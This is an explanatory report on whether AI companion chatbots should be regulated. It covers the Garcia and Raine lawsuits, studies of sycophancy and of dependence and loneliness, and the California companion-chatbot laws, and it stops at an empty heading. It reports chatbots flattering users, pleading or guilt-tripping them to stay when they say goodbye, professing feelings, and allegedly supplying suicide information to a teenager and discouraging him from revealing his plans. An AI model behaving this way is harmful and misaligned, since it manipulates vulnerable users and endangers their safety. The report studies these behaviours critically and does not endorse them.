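# Should AI companion chatbots be regulated to prevent emotional manipulation and dependence?

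## Companion chatbots and the lawsuits over them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. People turn to them for friendship, romance, comfort and advice. These chatbots could not hold long, fluent conversations until they ran on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a given text by training on enormous amounts of writing. In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months confiding in a chatbot died by suicide. His mother sued the maker that October, and other families followed. By the end of 2026, California, New York and other states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and nine states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

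Critics accuse operators, the companies that offer companion chatbots, of emotional manipulation, which means influencing people through guilt, flattery, feigned feeling or similar means that bypass their judgement. They also accuse operators of fostering emotional dependence, which means reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that is hard to give up and harms the user or displaces other relationships. The lawsuits are a good place to begin because the plaintiffs had to identify particular features and conversations, and the companies had to respond.

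### What makes a chatbot a companion

Some companies sell companionship outright. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single character with a name, a face and a relationship setting such as friend or romantic partner. Nomi, a later rival, advertises how much its characters remember. On Character.AI, which belongs to Character Technologies, users write their own characters and publish them for others, so one person can talk to both a fictional queen and a self-described therapist.

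Other people use a general assistant for company. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a tool for homework, programming and office work, but it will also talk with users about grief. General assistants can therefore count as companion chatbots, and their audience is by far the larger one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. A rule that covered only apps marketed as companions would miss the product at issue in most of the lawsuits.

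Four features recur in the complaints. The first is a persona, a written description of a character that the operator or user supplies and the model plays. The second is persistent memory of earlier conversations. The software saves notes or old messages and gives the model the relevant ones before it replies, so a chatbot can ask on Thursday how Tuesday's exam went. The third is professed feelings, such as "I missed you", which follow from the persona because a model playing a devoted girlfriend produces the lines that character would speak. The fourth is that some apps message the user first, with a notification in the character's voice. None of these features is sinister on its own, and memory, for example, also saves a student from explaining the same confusion to a tutor twice.

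### How training on approval produces sycophancy

The plaintiffs also object to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. It can arise unintentionally from the ordinary process companies use to turn a raw language model into a pleasant conversationalist.

Developers begin by having the model write two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. They repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a second program, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices, usually with this rule:

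probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters should be equally likely to choose either reply, and a two-point lead for A means that they should choose A about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting version.

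Chatbots learn to flatter users from human ratings of their replies. Suppose a user writes that all their friends secretly despise them. One reply says the user sees people clearly, while another asks what happened. If raters prefer the agreeable reply slightly more often, the reward model gives agreement a slightly higher score. The last stage of training optimizes for that score, so a small preference among raters can become a consistent habit in the chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined human preference data of this kind and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose.

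In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of its absurd praise. The company withdrew the update within days. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a trial with a small group of users had gone well.

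That trial shows the commercial problem, because the people exposed to the product liked it. A company that earns money from subscriptions, or raises it on the strength of user numbers, has reason to favour engagement-maximizing design, meaning choices intended to make people use a product longer or more often. If validation brings people back, removing it means losing some of that use. But this incentive does not prove intent, and OpenAI also had reason to withdraw an update that was embarrassing the company. The families want courts to decide whether companies knowingly kept such features at the expense of vulnerable users.

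### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, started using Character.AI in April 2023, around his fourteenth birthday, according to his mother, Megan Garcia. She says that within a few months he grew withdrawn, left his school basketball team and spent his pocket money on a subscription. He talked at length with several characters, especially one modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. He told the character about his suicidal thoughts. Garcia alleges that the app neither alerted anyone nor ended the conversations, and that in the last exchange before his death, in February 2024, the character urged him to come home to it.

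Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that summer, in federal court in October 2024. Her central claims rest on product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous goods. In her design-defect claim, she alleged that the product was unreasonably dangerous as built because its characters posed as real people and it lacked effective protection for minors. In her failure-to-warn claim, she alleged that the maker knew of a danger and did not tell parents. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* also lists claims of negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

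The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot is a service producing ideas and expression, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, but only so far as her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Google and the two founders remained defendants. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project stressed that they had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the harms.

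"Sufficiently alleged" means that the plaintiff's facts, if true, would support a legal claim. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that they are true, so Conway never found that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no judge or jury will decide those questions in Garcia's case. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the defendants admitted no liability in the public filings. The case leaves one trial judge's ruling that such a suit can survive a motion to dismiss, and other courts need not follow it.

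### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that it was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Legislators have since named a law after Adam.

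Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* presents the account of Raine's parents. Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and asked it about chemistry, Spanish verbs and the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was writing to it about numbness and anxiety. When he mentioned feeling close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side he chose to show, while it had "seen it all" and was "still your friend". The family alleges that ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans where a relative might find it and step in.

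According to figures from the suit that Fortune (2025) reported, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If those figures are accurate, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger, and the question becomes what the company had designed it to do next.

The Raines allege that OpenAI made deliberate choices on that point. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, they say, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Raine's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January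 to more than 300 a day by April. The timing suggests the new instructions may have contributed, but a teenager in a worsening crisis might have written far more even under the old ones.

The parents' complaint makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They object to persistent memory, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. They also contend that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint, quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). The parents want damages and court orders. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) lists three orders, which would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse questions about self-harm methods and warn people about psychological dependency.

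OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively from the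 chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

A hundred referrals to a helpline do not refute the claim that ChatGPT kept the conversation going for months, since both can be true. The misuse argument looks weak because the boy was 16 and OpenAI's own software had been flagging the alleged misuse. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger defence, because they make it hard to say what would have happened without ChatGPT. Even so, under California law a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause.

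On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. It did not say that this happened to Raine, but companion chatbots typically have long conversations with their users.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the case with eleven others and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1. One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*,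 that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death.

A central dispute in the San Francisco litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families could not rely on strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and would have to prove negligence. No jury has yet heard the Raine case.

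The lawyers who asked for coordination described the dangerous features in the same words as the Raine complaint, including a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", so the 33 complaints should not be counted as separate confirmations of the same design flaw. Testimony and internal company documents will be needed to establish whether the description is accurate.

### From private suits to public enforcement

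The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025, two weeks after the Raines sued. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce their age limits. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so the orders do not imply that it found any company broke the law.

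In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Character Technologies and the maker of Replika, warning that their chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already violate state law. They asked for safety testing before release, independent audits and a procedure for reporting incidents, and gave the companies until mid-January to commit to these measures. The letter is not legally binding, but the companies know that the attorneys general can sue.

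Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some suits go well beyond companionship, covering bad tax advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

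The choice of law matters because the Raines must connect ChatGPT to one boy's death, while a state suing under a consumer protection statute can generally win by proving that a company deceived the public, without proving what caused any particular injury. States had just used the same approach against Meta, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connected the new suits to Meta's settlement over children's safety. Forty-two attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, but only eight are now suing OpenAI, seven of them Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

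Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it would rather work with states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet ruled on whether the accusations are true.

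### What the companies changed

Meta acted first, under pressure from the press. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them. Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and conversations about self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters.

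OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can limit features, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive a notice if the system detects signs of serious distress. The controls apply only if a parent sets them up, and a teenager can unlink the account, though the parent is then notified. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits. For adults it announced a "trusted contact", a person the user chooses in advance whom OpenAI can notify when the user may need support.

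Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for minors. It capped their use at two hours a day, lowered the cap over the following weeks and closed the feature to them on November 25, leaving tools for making stories and videos. This was a real sacrifice for a company whose business was open-ended chat and whose users were often young. The ban's effectiveness depends on age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Character.AI said it would estimate age from a user's behaviour on the service and use an outside verification firm for doubtful cases, so a 15-year-old whom the software misclassifies as an adult can keep chatting as before.

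## What studies show about manipulation, dependence and loneliness

Researchers have run experiments that partly test how often chatbots manipulate users and what months of ordinary use do to a person. The lawsuits cannot show either, because they concern people who died or were badly hurt. Nearly all the participants in the experiments were adults, although much of the public argument is about teenagers.

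### Chatbots that plead with users to stay

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched the records of three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. Among the longest conversations, the share passed 50%. A farewell gives an operator that wants people to stay a clear signal that they are about to leave.

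The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, trade four messages with the companion and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. PolyBuzz answered with guilt, pressure or some other manipulative tactic 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average across these five was 37.4%. One companion said it existed solely for the user and begged them not to leave, and another role-played grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

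Flourish's clean record shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay. It is weaker evidence that the other companies wrote these lines on purpose. On Character.AI, for example, some of these lines may have come from personas users wrote.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply was chosen at random from a neutral goodbye and five tactics for keeping them in the chat. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline claim of a fourteenfold increase fits only the message counts, since the longest average stay was about six times as long as the stay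 after a neutral goodbye.

Curiosity explained the extra use after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the pushier replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A second experiment with 1,160 adults found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not need an established bond.

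A last experiment helps show whether competition would solve the problem. The researchers showed each of 1,137 adults one of the replies and asked whether they would quit the app. Needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit. The "one more thing" reply, which keeps users longest, did not, scoring 43 out of 100 for intention to quit against 46 for a neutral goodbye. Competition might therefore discourage crude manipulation but do little to stop the most effective kind.

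The main weakness is that participants were paid to have a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Staying eighty seconds longer does not show emotional dependence, and nobody followed up to see whether they came back. Someone who has confided in a companion for months might feel much guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore its pleas to stay.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Dependence takes longer to study. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale of 1 to 5, with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when away from it.

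The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered questions, which were about these same two variables. Participants chose how long to talk, and averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to nearly 28.

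The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People assigned to either of the two voices were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text (coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04) and less dependent (0.07 and 0.11). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. The expressive voice therefore did no worse than text, though critics might have expected it to make people more dependent.

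Even these comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, and the voices changed how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and expressive-voice users 6.2. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares an unusually keen text user with an ordinary expressive-voice user, which partly undoes the randomization.

People who talked to the chatbot longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and this finding drew the most attention. Participants chose how long to talk, so the finding is a correlation. The chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Adjusting for each person's starting score helps somewhat, but the team first measured dependence after a week of use, when some attachment could already have formed. *Chatbot Companionship*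 (2024), an earlier survey of active companion users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, average loneliness fell slightly, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Most participants had never used a companion app, and five minutes a day is far less use than the hundreds of daily chats described in the Raine complaint.

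Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would most likely include no such case, yet the same rate among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would mean 90,000 people harmed. Researchers look for these cases more directly by studying heavy users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to growing attachment, cites an analysis of an online community for people with AI partners that found emotional dependency, detachment from reality and grief when a company replaced a model. Such a community attracts the most attached users, so studying it can show that severe dependence exists but not how common it is.

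### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy is easier to test, because its effect on a person's judgement can appear within one conversation. In *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They calculated

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

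and compared it with the rate in human advice from Reddit and newspaper-style columnists. The summary reports that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That wording undersells the result. The paper's chart for general advice questions shows an average gap of 48 above a human rate of 39%, so the gap is in percentage points and the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. The Decoder gives the range across models as 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

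The 87% figure counts only replies that clearly approve or clearly disapprove, and most replies did neither. The typical model took a clear side on only 885 of 3,027 advice questions. In a second test, the researchers used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human figure for that test is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that the companies have since replaced, so the rates may not describe today's chatbots.

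The experiments on people should stay relevant for longer. In the most realistic one, 800 American adults each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat it as the reverse. On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends than those who got the other one. They also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

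The effects on judgement were larger among another 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in a dispute. Some read the reply in a warm, friendly style and others in a machine-like one, but this made no significant difference to how right they felt. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed them just as much. This suggests that labelling replies as AI-generated may not protect users from flattery.

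The biggest gap in the study's design is the lack of a neutral chatbot. The study compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people contrite. The researchers left out a neutral version because they had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. It is also unclear that more apology is always better. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been in the wrong, and a person whose partner bullies them may need to hear that they are not to blame. Although the title refers to dependence, the experiments measured whether people said they wanted to use the chatbot again after one sitting, not whether they had formed a habit that was hard to give up.

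### Can a companion relieve loneliness?

De Freitas, whose team documented the clingy goodbyes, has also produced some of the best evidence that AI companions can help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), he and other colleagues had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. But over the week, loneliness fell faster in the control group, by 1.42 points a day compared with 0.92 among those who chatted. The researchers attributed the general decline to the repeated surveys. They also analysed only the people who completed all seven days, who may have liked the chats more than those who dropped out. The experiment supports short-term relief but provides little evidence about whether that relief accumulates.

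How much a companion relieves loneliness depends on what it is compared with. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a trial in which texting a randomly assigned person every day helped more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. In a three-week trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or play word games, and found no significant difference in social health between the two groups.

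In a more recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile. That group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

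Unlike Fang and colleagues, these researchers randomized whether people used AI at all. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. If that explains the result, an assistant can displace human contact without pretending to be a friend, and rules about flattery or professed feelings would not prevent it.

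The effect is small, though, and participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported feeling better because they expected to. About 76% of the two-week group answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the control group, which makes the larger difference in outcomes in that survey less certain. The researchers found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing. People who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had held an account for longer did. This gives little support for limiting daily minutes.

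### AI friendship and loneliness among the young

Surveys reach far more people than trials do, including some minors. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier on average.

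This could happen even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of them try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users, close to Gallup's share, and 150 of them, or 46%, are lonely. Among the 675 who never tried one, 22% are lonely. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely because lonely people were more likely to try a companion.

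Other circumstances could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. A young person with no money to go out, or no safe home to bring friends to, might be lonely and might talk to a chatbot. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reported that young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Gallup's researchers said their findings cannot settle which explanation is right. The survey results would also look the same if companions made some users withdraw. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests that they do, since it found that sustained AI companionship predicted less human contact and lower wellbeing.

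Determining how companion chatbots affect young people would require an experiment or repeated measurements of the same people. Existing surveys of minors mostly describe use. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) covered nearly 3,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in Brazil, France and the United States. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reported that nearly half of respondents in a four-country European survey of people aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Legislators can use such figures to estimate how many young people a rule would affect.

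### What Common Sense Media and the psychologists recommend

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, has recommended since April 2025 that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its staff and researchers at Stanford had posed as teenagers to test Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and the chatbots had given them sexual material and dangerous advice. In its later survey of 1,060 teenagers, nearly a third had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

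The American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, has not gone as far. In a June 2025 advisory on adolescents, it asked companies to add protections suited to young users, including reminders that they are talking to a machine and encouragement to seek human help. In a second advisory that November, it warned people of all ages against using chatbots in place of professional care. It also called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence, a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and more research, including randomized trials.

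Common Sense Media's tests show that the apps could produce harmful replies for an account that looked like a teenager's. The tests did not measure how often teenagers receive such replies or what happens to them afterwards, and no experiment described here measured the effect of companions on minors. Common Sense Media's recommendation is therefore a precaution, and a reasonable one if the possible harm includes suicide and the benefit is an hour's relief from loneliness. But teenagers with few alternatives would lose out. In the European survey, 68% said they found it easy to discuss their problems with friends, and about a third did not say this.

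The APA's proposals are more modest and so need less proof, but the evidence for them is uneven. The experiments on farewells give good reason to stop companions from pressing users of any age to stay, since the tactics kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. The case for reminding users that they are talking to an AI is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that adults who believed a reply came from an AI were no less affected by its flattery, though a reminder might still help a 13-year-old who has begun to think that a character is real.

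Researchers could test some of this on teenagers without exposing them to a manipulative chatbot. They could use Zhao and colleagues' method and pay teenagers who already use a chatbot to stop. This would require only volunteers, their parents' consent, and support for anyone who relies on the chatbot in a crisis.

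## What the California and New York laws require

California and New York each passed two laws on companion chatbots without waiting for experiments on teenagers. The 2025 laws mainly require operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The 2026 laws restrict how a chatbot may behave with minors. Much depends on the newer laws' exceptions, starting dates and treatment of users whose age the operator doesn't know, though press reports usually list only the forbidden behaviours.

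### SB 243, California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. A general assistant that edits spreadsheets and also comforts people after a breakup does not fit the exemption, because productivity is not its only use.

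Operators have two duties to users of every age. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, which includes referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis hotline or text line. The law does not require operators to alert anyone or end the conversation. If ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help as often as OpenAI contends, the referral rule alone might have made little difference in his case.

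SB 243 adds three duties when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must always disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written sexual role-play could fall outside the third duty. An operator that never learns a user's age avoids all three.

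From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The count could rise because more users are in distress or because detection has improved, so the figures will be hard to interpret without knowing how each company identifies suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

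### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. According to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), these include encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in erotic exchanges and putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety.

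Newsom supported the goal but wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

Newsom's objection to the wording was reasonable, whatever effect the lobbying had. A language model can produce so many different replies that testing can't rule out a bad one. If a chatbot encouraged disordered eating once in every ten million replies, an operator sending a billion replies a day could foresee about a hundred such replies daily. The only sure way to comply would be to exclude minors.

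Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI, which the Raines were then suing, to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and civil society groups criticized its contents and the decision to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors dropped it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), legislators then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, one of which became California's second chatbot law.

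### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reported that State Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, said the name honours Adam Raine. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but operators can no longer avoid their duties by not finding out a user's age. They must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

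For apps, age assurance will mostly rely on the phone's operating system. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a separate California law requires operating systems to collect an age when someone sets up an account and to pass apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. In a web browser, where that signal may be missing, the chatbot's operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Draft state regulations would accept methods such as facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement.

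*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets several defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. The chatbot cannot send push notifications, a continuous session ends after one hour, and total use of one operator's chatbots is limited to two hours a day. Persistent memory is off for users under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from weakening over time. An operator that has not checked an adult's age must apply the same defaults to that adult.

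The law also lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent with minors. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, flattering the user out of proportion to the context, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks and telling the user to hide their use. Another is claiming to understand a minor because of a special relationship, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it told Raine that it had "seen it all". Parents can relax the time limits but cannot waive these duties. Because the law requires reasonable measures rather than a chatbot incapable of misbehaving, one bad reply does not automatically break it, which also avoids the main flaw in AB 1064.

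SB 1119 requires more of an operator in a crisis than SB 243 does. If the operator concludes that a minor is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that would endanger the minor, or connect the minor directly to a crisis line. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help families who later sue.

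Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them and document what it did to reduce those risks. The first outside audit is due by January 2029, with further audits every two years, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption will probably cover many of the smaller companies that sell companionship outright. Operators must publish a summary of each audit. The full reports remain confidential, although the attorney general can demand one for cause.

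Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An injured minor can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 does not apply to these claims.

### A six-month gap in California

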